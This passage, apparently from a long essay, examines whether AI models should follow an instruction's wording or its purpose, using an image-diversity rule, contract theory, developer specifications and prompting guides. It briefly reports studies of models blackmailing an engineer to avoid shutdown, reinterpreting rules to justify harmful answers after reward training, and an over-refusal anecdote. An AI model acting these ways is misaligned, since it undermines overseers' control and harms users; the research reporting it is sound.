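Now suppose the author wrote "Show people of varied ethnicity, including in historical scenes". The probability of this wording is still 0.9 under A, but only 0.01 under B, because an author who didn't want the rule to apply to historical scenes would write this only by mistake. The probability of A rises to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0095), or about 0.83.

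A model usually can't tell which requests an author considered. Suppose the instruction doesn't mention history, and the model thinks there is an even chance that the author thought of historical pictures before writing it. Under B, an author who had thought of them would leave out the exception only 1 percent of the time, so B predicts the wording with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.455. The table adds the case in which the model is 90 percent sure that the author thought of them:

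| Wording | Did the author think of historical pictures? | A predicts the wording | B predicts the wording | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of history | No | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| No mention of history | 50% likely | 0.9 | 0.455 | 0.09 |
| No mention of history | 90% likely | 0.9 | 0.099 | 0.32 |
| "Including in historical scenes" | Yes | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.83 |

An author's silence about soldiers is therefore weak evidence of wanting them varied, unless the author almost certainly thought of them.

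How confident the model needs to be before applying the rule depends on how bad each error would be. If the probability that the rule covers historical scenes is 0.83, the model should vary the people in them unless a wrongly varied picture is nearly five times as bad as a wrongly uniform one.

The low probabilities of A in the first two rows come mostly from the prior. If the model had started with even odds between A and B, the first row would still give even odds. The calculation stops the model from reading too much into the wording, but the model still needs to know what people want from a picture of 1943. An author can help by stating the rule's purpose, as some developers advise. Otherwise the model has to rely on general knowledge of what people expect.

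### Terms that nobody writes down

People who make contracts rely all the time on knowledge of what a contract is for. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function to a contract with a human worker. A contract is complete if it covers every action and circumstance, which real contracts almost never do. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer agrees to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. This seemingly complete agreement doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. The parties wouldn't intend to require the seller to deliver after the hurricane or the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

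Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's reasons for such gaps also apply to the diversity rule. The developer may not think of the soldiers, or may decide that an exception for them isn't worth drafting. The developer may also be unable to describe an "open" request unambiguously, or may plan to revise the rule after seeing how it works. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Law Informs Code* (2022) makes the same point about deployed AI systems, which will always meet situations that their training did not include.

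Contracts work despite their gaps because courts and custom supply implied terms that bind the parties. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. The robot knocks over a vase in its path because its reward function doesn't include vases. A human worker whose contract pays only for boxes would walk around the vase. She knows she might have to pay for it or lose future work, and she might feel ashamed of breaking it.

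A rule against disturbing anything in the room would be a poor substitute. If the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients, nobody will care about the vase. But if the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and hinder their recovery, they may care a great deal. The worker handles these cases by predicting what her community would condemn. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to learn to make these predictions, because they think writing a community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. The machine would also need something in place of the worker's fear of penalties and sense of shame.

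Implied terms reflect a community's expectations, while inverse reward design tries to infer what one designer wanted. For the soldiers of 1943, both approaches lead to the same picture. But a publisher of alternate-history novels might want varied soldiers, which most people would consider a mistake, so the community's expectations would mislead the model. When the request is for "a chief executive", the community disagrees about how much variety the picture should show. Parties to a contract could take such a disagreement to court, but a model has to answer immediately. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether AI will need its own legal institutions to resolve ambiguities.

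### Reasons in developers' own documents

Language models have far more information about people's expectations than the robots of 2017 had, and some developers now rely on it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, relies on judgement rather than rigid rules in most situations. It keeps a few "hard constraints", things Claude should never do, but otherwise mostly describes considerations for Claude to weigh and explains the reasons for them.

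Anthropic gives two arguments for favouring judgement over strict rules. It considers Claude highly capable and wants to trust it as people trust experienced professionals, who don't work from rigid checklists. It also believes that judgement combined with a few well-understood rules generalises better than unexplained constraints.

Anthropic gives the example of the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". Following it would usually do no harm, but in unusual cases it isn't in the person's interest. For example, the recommendation would be useless and perhaps hurtful to a user who already sees a therapist and wants help with a eulogy. Anthropic worries less about this one bad answer than about what Claude would learn from being trained to give it. Claude might learn to put protecting itself ahead of the person's needs, even in conversations that have nothing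 to do with emotions.

Anthropic presents this hypothesis about training as its current understanding. The goblin case provides some support, since it shows that a narrow reward can have wide effects, but it doesn't show that a model draws conclusions about its own character from the rules it has to follow.

OpenAI puts more weight on who gave an instruction. Its Model Spec, the counterpart of Anthropic's constitution, ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users by authority. When instructions conflict, models should prioritise "the letter and spirit" of those with higher authority, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*. Under the Model Spec, a model working as an agent should also fill in details that its instructions leave out, while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

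The phrase "letter and spirit" helps when a user tries to evade a developer's rule through a gap in its wording. It helps less with the soldiers, where following the letter of the diversity rule defeats its spirit. But many of the Model Spec's provisions are guidelines, which OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes as default behaviours, so they leave room for context.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, agrees that the system can't work well unless models follow the spirit of rules, and he thinks language models are good at this. But he warns that a very capable model could reason from the spirit of its rules to conclusions their authors would reject, as the robots do in Isaac Asimov's fiction.

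### Can models use a rule's purpose?

Models do consider a rule's purpose when asked whether someone broke it. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, used short stories that separate a rule's wording from its purpose. In one, a restaurant forbids dogs so that pets don't disturb the customers. A noisy pet dog violates both the wording and the purpose. A well-behaved service dog violates only the wording, and a squawking parrot violates only the purpose. Like the German soldiers, the service dog falls within a rule's written scope but outside its intended scope.

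The researchers gave the stories to 115 people and to four models from 2024, and each participant or copy of a model rated whether the character had broken the rule. Both wording and purpose affected the ratings of every model, as they did with people. Models could have memorised the published stories and people's answers to them, so the researchers wrote new stories after the models' training data ended and gave them to half of the participants and half of the copies. The results were similar. With the published stories, violating the wording raised the models' ratings by 3.1 to 4.2 points, and violating the purpose raised them by 1.7 to 2.6. With the new stories, the increases were 2.6 to 3.5 points for wording and 2.4 to 3.2 for purpose. People also gave slightly less weight to the wording in the new stories.

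Nunes and colleagues tested 13 models across all their experiments. Increasing the amount of reasoning made no detectable difference for most of the models where the researchers could adjust it, but it led Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-oss to give more weight to a rule's purpose.

Each story includes the rule's purpose and a direct question about the rule. A diversity instruction in a system prompt usually has no stated purpose, and the user just asks for a picture, so nothing prompts the model to consider whether the rule applies. Lu and colleagues found a similar contrast with stored preferences. Models chose correctly among prepared replies but often misapplied the preference when they wrote their own. A model that can recognise a rule's purpose therefore may not consider that purpose unless prompted.

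Training can make a stated reason affect what a model does in new situations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about a specification, then fine-tuned them on examples of the behaviour. Two models were fine-tuned on identical examples, in which the assistant preferred certain cheeses, but their specifications gave different reasons for those preferences. The reason was affordability in one and favouring America in the other. The first model then favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

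The examples alone fit both rules, just as Alice's reward fit any view of lava, and the explanation determined which rule the model learned. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, because including both in the same documents wasn't enough.

The same study compared models trained on rules alone with models trained on rules and an explanation of the values behind them. Those trained on rules alone more often reinterpreted a rule to justify breaking it, so explaining a rule can also make a model less likely to invent an exception.

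In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested reasons in a different form. They wanted to stop models from misbehaving in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on examples of good behaviour reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22 to 15 percent, and including ethical deliberation in the example answers reduced it to 3 percent. Another set of examples, in which the model advised users facing ethical dilemmas, worked as well as data that closely imitated the test, but used 3 million tokens instead of 85 million.

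These effects are large, but the experiment compared answers with and without reasoning, so it doesn't show how much an explanation adds to a written rule. Blackmail is also a clear case that any sensible rule would forbid. Neither this experiment nor the one on reinterpreted rules measured whether a model correctly exempts a harmless case.

Another team found that the reason behind a rule made little difference. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained copies of the open model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules:

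- The first stated the rules without a reason.
- The second required the model to follow them because its constitution assigned them.
- The third derived the other rules from a rule to be pro-American. It justified the rule against harm by arguing that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

Khursheed and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Afterwards, the three models gave harmful answers at about the same rate. They were also about equally likely to argue that their rule didn't cover the request, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon".

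The researchers trained only one model on each constitution, and all three had 20 billion parameters, so they could have missed a moderate difference. Their third constitution is also a poor test of purpose, because concern for the world's trust in American AI gives a model a motive to avoid harm but little help in deciding which requests are harmful. A reason such as "because instructions for a weapon could get someone killed" would apply directly to the shiv. Still, the experiment suggests that an explanation offers little protection once a reward consistently favours breaking the rule.

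*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports a limited benefit even without such a reward. The researchers trained models on documents about a charter with seven clauses, then fine-tuned them on examples that involved only five. The models followed those five almost perfectly, with or without the documents. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in a smaller, 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

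Explanations can't settle a case if the principles behind the rules conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes scenarios that force a choice between two values a specification endorses. The behaviour of twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases. Strong disagreement tended to indicate a fault in the specification, such as a contradiction or an ambiguous principle.

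The number is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers generated the scenarios to provoke disagreement. Models from different companies could also disagree because of their training, but *Mind the Gap* (2026), which reviews this work, notes that problems appeared even among models trained on the same specification. When principles leave a case open, how a model handles it depends on the training process and the people who rate answers for it, and the specification's writers may never find out what was settled.

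### The case for the letter

A developer can avoid some of this uncertainty by having the model follow the wording. Anyone who reads "Show people of varied ethnicity" can predict what a literal model will do with the request for soldiers, even if the result is bad. An auditor can check compliance by looking at the pictures, whereas people can disagree about whether a model made a reasonable guess about the developer's purpose. A literal failure also shows the developer that the rule needs work. If the model corrects for the fault without reporting it, the fault stays in the prompt and may cause failures when the developer switches to another model.

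Anthropic accepts part of this argument. *Claude's new constitution* says that specific rules and bright lines can make a model more predictable, and Anthropic still uses them for its hard constraints.

Following an instruction literally also protects choices that its author made deliberately. Suppose a theatre company stages history with a varied cast, as *Hamilton* does, and instructs an image model to vary people "including in historical scenes". With the prior of 0.05 used earlier, the model would assign a probability of 0.83 to the company meaning what it wrote. With a prior of 0.001, which all but rules out that anyone wants this, the probability would be only about 0.08, and the model would override a clear instruction as if it were a mistake. Schauer's argument for holding judges and police officers to the wording of rules, even when this leads to some bad results, addresses the same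 kind of overconfidence.

Models acting as judges can follow formal rules closely. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Sympathy affected the judges more than precedent did, while law students resembled GPT-4o. Posner and Saran also tried to prompt GPT-4o to decide more like the judges, without success.

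A Washington Post piece, reproduced in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that the judges' response to sympathy shows either their fallibility or their wisdom, and whether this is a virtue in the models depends on which view one takes. Posner has doubts about formalism. In an April 2026 lecture, described in the law school's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he reported that models had also applied the rules consistently and without error in a complicated case about which jurisdiction's law to use, where human judges were inconsistent and made mistakes. He then pointed out that law students apply the law rigidly too, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

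A later study, *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), supports the original finding with newer models and many more decisions. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments, which produced about 50,000 decisions. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to decide justly ignored the law, whereas people balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less formalist, but they remained much more rigid than people.

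These results probably conflict less than they seem to with those of Nunes and colleagues, whose models gave considerable weight to purpose. Sympathy for a defendant is different from the purpose of a precedent, so a judge could ignore sympathy and still consider what each rule is for. For example, an exception for the service dog follows from the reason for banning dogs, whether or not anyone sympathizes with the owner. Some disagreement probably remains, because Katz and Zamir's broader measure of justice may overlap more with a rule's purpose. The wording of the task may explain part of it, since their models followed whichever standard the prompt named.

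Literal reading is also less predictable than it appears, because somebody has to decide what the words mean. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* reports on research by Carissa Chen, who put 100 historical questions about the ordinary meaning of legal texts to 16 commercial models. She concluded from more than 800,000 queries that their answers were arbitrary and inconsistent over time. A commercial model asked whether a tomato is a vegetable may answer differently six months later, though a person probably would not. Katz and Zamir, by contrast, found that models varied less than people. The two findings are compatible if a model is consistent within one experiment but changes when its developer updates it. A developer who wants predictability from literal rules should therefore expect to recheck how the model interprets them after each update.

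A model that follows a rule's purpose can explain why it made an exception, but Posner warned in his lecture that it isn't clear whether the reasons models give are what drives their decisions. An auditor therefore can't rely on the explanation alone and would have to compare the model's behaviour across many cases.

### Rules that suit each approach

The argument from purpose is most convincing for rules about style, format and variety. People write these rules with everyday requests in mind, and the purpose is usually obvious. A wrong guess also does little harm, since a user who gets the wrong picture can ask for another. If a model left emojis out of a condolence letter despite a user's general preference for them, hardly anyone would object that it had overruled the user.

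The argument for following a rule literally is strongest where the rule's author has considered the case and decided it, as the theatre company did. It also applies to rules whose reasons the model can't see. Suppose a manufacturer instructs its support chatbot not to discuss a certain battery. If a customer asks how long the battery lasts, the model might infer an exception because the question looks harmless, but the manufacturer may be in a lawsuit over the battery's lifespan. The model's guess about what the manufacturer would want is unreliable because it knows so little about the company's situation.

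Models need to be especially careful when inferring exceptions to restrictions on their own behaviour. An exception to the diversity rule only changes a picture, but an exception to a rule against helping with weapons permits the model to do something dangerous. Users can also misstate a rule's purpose to get an exception, for example by claiming that it was never meant for professionals like them. A rule with no exceptions is harder to argue away, but the more broadly it is worded, the more harmless requests the model will refuse. Anthropic's constitution sets hard constraints for a few severe harms, and for most other matters it explains its reasoning and relies on the model's judgement.

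When neither the rule's wording nor its purpose settles a case, the model can ask, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested for their robots. A chatbot could ask the user in one short message whether the apostles should look as Leonardo painted them or as they would have looked in first-century Judea. An agent that works unattended overnight can't get an answer before morning, but it could choose the action that is easier to undo and leave the developer a note about the assumption it made.

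## Writing and testing instructions with an explicit scope

A developer can make an instruction less ambiguous by stating when it applies. Anthropic and OpenAI publish guides on how to do this, but the guides seldom include data. Both companies see many prompts fail, so when they warn that a certain wording causes problems with a particular model, someone has probably seen it happen. The warning is weaker evidence of how often or why it happens, and both companies have an interest in blaming a customer's prompt rather than the model.

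### Old prompts on new models

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, as of October 2026, describes Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as more responsive to the system prompt than earlier models. Some developers had written lines such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." because earlier models used tools too little. With Opus 4.5 and 4.6, these lines may cause overtriggering, where the model uses a tool when it doesn't need to. Anthropic recommends a plain "Use this tool when..." instead.

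That edit changes only the tone. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also suggests changing the rule's condition by replacing a blanket default to use a tool with an instruction to use it when it would help the model understand the problem. This narrows the rule's written scope, *W*, from every request to those where the tool would help. Anthropic warns that telling the model to use a tool whenever it is in doubt will cause overtriggering.

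OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* describes a similar problem at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor's prompt told the model to "Be THOROUGH when gathering information" and get the full picture before replying. This had worked with older models, which needed the instruction. GPT-5 gathered information readily without it, and on small tasks the line often made the model search repeatedly for information it already had. Cursor softened the wording and removed "maximize" from the label on that part of the prompt. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 then made better decisions about when to search.

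The revised prompt also told GPT-5 to gather more information if it wasn't confident that an edit it had made fully did what the user asked. So Cursor made the instruction both gentler and more specific, and OpenAI doesn't report how much each change helped.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* provides some of the few figures in these guides. In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding-agent tests, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 percent and cut token use by 41 to 66 percent. OpenAI advises treating these ranges as directional and does not give the number of tests. A leaner prompt could mean fewer repeated instructions, fewer examples or simpler tool descriptions, so the figures provide little evidence about scope in particular.

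OpenAI also warns that repeating an instruction such as "ask first" can make GPT-5.6 request approval for safe actions that the user expects. Repetition seems to make the model apply the rule more widely, even though it adds no cases to *W*. OpenAI suggests a single short policy that depends on the type of request. If the user asks for an explanation or a review, the model should report what it finds without changing anything. If the user asks for a fix, it should make the change and run harmless checks without asking. It should ask for confirmation before purchases, destructive actions, changes to outside systems or a large expansion of the task.

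### What a more literal model gets right and wrong

In 2025, Anthropic told developers that it had trained its Claude 4 models to follow instructions more precisely, and that customers who wanted the models to go "above and beyond" might have to ask for it. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* says the model "does not silently generalize an instruction from one item to another", particularly at lower effort settings, where it reasons less. A developer who wants a format used throughout a document should therefore write something like "Apply this formatting to every section, not just the first one". Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* has almost the same passage, so the two pages may not be independent evidence. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* says that model interprets prompts in a "literal and thorough manner".

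Whether a more literal model helps depends on the rule's wording. With the rule "When the user asks for a picture of people, vary their ethnicity", such a model should do better on requests for football players or an empty mountain lake, where the wording matches the intention, but worse on requests for German soldiers in 1943 or a busy street market, where it doesn't.

Some invented numbers show how the balance can shift. Suppose a literal model follows the wording 98 percent of the time. A looser model gives the right result 92 percent of the time when wording and intention agree, and 60 percent of the time when they disagree. If they disagree for a fraction *d* of requests, the error rates are:

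- Literal model: 0.02(1 − *d*) + 0.98*d*
- Looser model: 0.08(1 − *d*) + 0.40*d*

The two rates are equal when *d* is about 0.094, so the literal model makes fewer errors overall only if the wording is wrong for less than about 9 percent of requests. Even then, it fails on nearly all the requests for which the wording is wrong.

Anthropic's guides to both models describe a real case from code review. A developer's prompt might tell the model to "only report high-severity issues" or "don't nitpick". An earlier model might have partly ignored this. Anthropic writes that Opus 4.8 may investigate just as thoroughly and find the bugs, but leave out those it considers too minor. Precision, the share of reported problems that are real, typically rises, but recall, the share of real bugs that the model reports, can fall. The developer would have wanted to hear about an omitted bug that looked minor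 but corrupted customers' data.

Anthropic suggests having the model report every finding with a severity and a confidence level, then filtering the list in a separate step. A developer who wants a single step should define the threshold concretely. For example, the prompt could tell the model to report any bug that might cause incorrect behaviour, a failed test or a misleading result, and to omit only style and naming issues.

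Anthropic attributes the lower recall to the customer's set-up and thinks the model is unlikely to have become worse at finding bugs. This is plausible, but the guide gives no figures. A developer could check by deleting the line about severity and running the model again on code with known bugs.

A model that reads instructions literally might also carry out an action without applying its condition when the two are in different sentences. *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read*, a personal blog post on rentierdigital.xyz, says this is why Opus 4.7 refused to edit harmless code after a reminder about malware, but acknowledges that Anthropic has not confirmed the explanation.

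### One instruction in four versions

OpenAI advises developers using GPT-5.5 to keep words such as "always" and "never" for rules that must hold in every case, such as safety rules and required output fields. For judgement calls, such as when to search or ask a question, it recommends decision rules, which specify what the model's choice should depend on. OpenAI's Codex instruction about goblins combined an absolute "never" with a judgement call about relevance.

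Whether a request leaves ethnicity open is a judgement call too. The developer of an image generator could rewrite the diversity instruction in stages, with each version after the second adding to the one before:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Absolute | "Always show people of varied ethnicity." |
| Conditional | "If the request leaves people's ethnicity open, vary it. Otherwise, show the people the request describes." |
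| With its reason | Adds: "Our image model draws mostly white people unless told otherwise, and users who leave ethnicity open should see a wider range. Users who ask for particular people want an accurate picture." |
| With two examples | Adds: "For example, vary the people in 'a team of surgeons'. Do not vary them in 'German soldiers in 1943', because the army and the date settle who they were." |

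The absolute version covers the soldiers, so a model that follows it literally will apply it to them. The conditional version excludes them if the model recognises that the request determines their ethnicity. It also specifies what to do when the condition is false, so the model does not have to infer it.

The reason helps the model decide what "open" means. Anthropic gives the example of "NEVER use ellipses", which it considers more effective if the prompt explains that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and can't pronounce them. Anthropic publishes no comparison of the two versions, but it expects Claude to generalise from the explanation. Claude might then also avoid emojis, which the instruction doesn't mention, or allow an ellipsis in a file that won't be read aloud. A reason can extend a rule or narrow it, and narrowing is a risk if the developer gives only one of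 several reasons. For example, if ellipses also break the company's website, Claude could put one there because the prompt mentions only speech.

The two examples show the limits of the rule's scope. The soldiers are a useful example outside the scope because the request determines their ethnicity without naming it. An empty mountain lake would teach the model almost nothing, since few models would add people to it. Anthropic recommends examples that vary enough for Claude not to pick up unintended patterns. Two examples can't vary much, and a model could apply the rule only to professions or treat every date as an exception. A developer who sees either mistake could add another pair of examples, although each addition makes the prompt longer.

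Anthropic has published an instruction that combines several of these elements, for developers to copy exactly into applications whose users might ask about doses of medicine. In two of the versions, the first line limits it to cases where someone "explicitly says the medicine is for a child" and is not a healthcare professional asking for work. The instruction then gives the reason, which is that a small error can seriously harm an infant or toddler, and requires Claude to take the dose from the product's label rather than from memory.

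Anthropic words the instruction differently for different models. One version adds that adults asking about their own medicine should be told the standard dose, and that Claude should assume the question is about an adult if nobody mentions a child. Anthropic doesn't explain the addition, but may have made it because that model had applied the caution about children to adults.

Even this instruction's scope is unclear. In one version, the first line limits the block to medicine for children, but under the last paragraph, Claude should not give a dose to someone who mentions emotional distress and should address the distress instead. Anthropic presumably wants this to protect adults too, but on a literal reading the first line excludes them.

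### Testing both sides of the boundary

To find out whether a new version works, a developer can use contrast tests, like Lu and colleagues' pair about the coffee counter. For the diversity instruction, some pairs might be:

| Inside the intended scope | Outside the intended scope |
|---|---|
| Rowers in a boat | A Viking crew in a longship |
| A football team in the changing room | England's 1966 World Cup team in the changing room |
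| Friends sharing a birthday cake | Identical triplets sharing a birthday cake |
| A wedding in a garden | A wedding in a village in rural Japan |
| Visitors at an exhibition about 1943 | German sailors on a submarine in 1943 |

Both requests in the last pair contain the year, so a model that treats any old date as an exception will fail on the exhibition request. The developer should leave debatable requests out of the test, such as the one involving the king in a fantasy game. The developer should also leave out the examples in the prompt, since the model already has instructions for handling them.

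The developer sends each request to the model that rewrites prompts and checks whether it added varied ethnicities. This gives two rates:

- Application rate, *a*: the share of requests inside the scope to which the model applied the rule.
- Silence rate, *s*: the share of requests outside the scope to which it did not.

Under-application lowers *a*, and over-application lowers *s*. A model that always varies people has *a* = 1 and *s* = 0, and one that never does has *a* = 0 and *s* = 1. Both get half the requests right, even though their behavior doesn't depend on the condition.

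Suppose the developer tests the four versions on 20 pairs. These results are invented:

| Version | Application rate | Silence rate | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 20/20 (100%) | 2/20 (10%) | 2 |
| Conditional | 17/20 (85%) | 13/20 (65%) | 11 |
| With its reason | 18/20 (90%) | 15/20 (75%) | 14 |
| With two examples | 16/20 (80%) | 19/20 (95%) | 15 |

The condition greatly reduces over-application but introduces some under-application. Adding the reason improves both rates. The examples then raise the silence rate by 20 percentage points and lower the application rate by 10. Perhaps reading about the soldiers leads the model to treat the exhibition about 1943 as settled too. The last column hardly changes, so a developer who looked only at it would miss that the two errors had moved in opposite directions.

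Whether to keep the examples depends on how often each kind of request occurs and how bad each error is. Suppose only 30 of every 1,000 real requests specify or imply the people's ethnicity, as in the earlier example of a misleading average. If the test's error rates held for all 1,000, adding the examples would prevent 6 wrongly varied pictures and leave 97 more without the variety they should have. The examples would be worth keeping only if a wrongly varied picture were at least about 16 times as bad as one that lacked variety. After the reaction to Gemini's soldiers, some developers would judge it to be that much worse.

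The figure of 97 is probably too high, however, because the test consists of difficult pairs and most real requests are easier than the exhibition about 1943. A second, random sample of ordinary requests would give a better estimate of under-application in use, though the pairs are better for discovering what the model gets wrong.

Twenty pairs are also too few to measure small changes, so the fall from 18 to 16 could easily be chance. If each version got different requests, the developer would need about 200 in-scope requests per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall from 90 to 80 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. Using the same requests for both versions usually reduces that number. The developer should also repeat each request, because a model can answer it differently each time.

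The developer should set some pairs aside until the wording is final, because editing the instruction until it passes every pair may produce a prompt that works on those pairs but few other cases.

### Where tested wording can still fail

A contrast test contains only cases that someone thought of, so if the developer didn't think of historical pictures when writing the rule, the test will probably lack them too. Complaints, real requests and suggestions from people outside the team can help fill such gaps. Anthropic recommends showing a prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task, since anything that confuses the colleague will probably confuse Claude. The colleague could also try to name a request for which the rule would give an absurd result.

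Companies that write these guides miss cases too. To stop GPT-6 Astra from pausing when a user wants it to act, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* suggests a prompt that has the model treat requests for action phrased as "can you..." as instructions to do the work. This suits "Can you fix this test?" But someone who asks "Can you undo a merge in Git?" may only want to know whether it is possible, and a model that responds only to the words "can you" could start changing their files. The two questions would make a good contrast test.

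Instructions that work separately can also conflict. OpenAI's GPT-5 guide includes a deliberately flawed prompt for CareFlow, a fictional assistant that books medical appointments. One rule requires the model to look up a patient's profile before doing anything else, and another requires it to direct urgent cases to emergency services immediately. Each rule could pass its own tests, but the two conflict when a patient reports chest pain. OpenAI warns that contradictions can harm GPT-5 more than other models, because GPT-5 uses up reasoning trying to reconcile them. OpenAI fixed the prompt by telling the model to skip the profile lookup in an emergency.

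OpenAI's other fix to the prompt seems incomplete. One rule forbids booking an appointment unless the patient's chart records explicit consent, while another originally required the model to assign urgent patients a slot without contacting them. In the corrected version, the model informs the patient first. A patient can be informed without consenting, so the two rules could still conflict if the model applies them literally. The developer should therefore test the complete prompt, including on requests where more than one rule applies.

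The conflicting instruction may be outside the prompt. Agents often read instruction files, such as skills, which explain how to do particular tasks, and AGENTS.md, which contains a software project's rules. OpenAI warns that Astra can be more sensitive to these files than earlier models and that unclear or conflicting guidance may make it stop work early. It strongly recommends auditing the files and stating that the user's instructions take precedence over a skill's. It also suggests telling the model to quote the line that made it pause. The model may be wrong about why it paused, but the developer can check by removing the quoted line and seeing whether the model still pauses.

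Finally, a wording that passes every test on one model may fail on the next. Anthropic's long instruction to avoid bullet points and heavy formatting helps with some Claude models, but it can make Claude Fable 5.1, which already uses less formatting, leave out structure that the content needs. Claude Opus 5 may check its work too much if old instructions tell it to check, so Anthropic recommends deleting them. OpenAI warns that "Be concise" can make GPT-5.6 too brief, because it already writes more concisely than GPT-5.5.

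Developers also can't assume that each new model will be more literal than the last. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 as better at inferring a user's goal from context, and GPT-6 Astra as more likely to ask a question where earlier models would have made an assumption. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommended starting again with the smallest prompt that does the job instead of carrying over every old instruction. The contrast tests are easier to keep than the wording, because with any model the rowers should still vary and the Viking crew should not. Developers can therefore use the same pairs to find out which old instructions a new model still needs.
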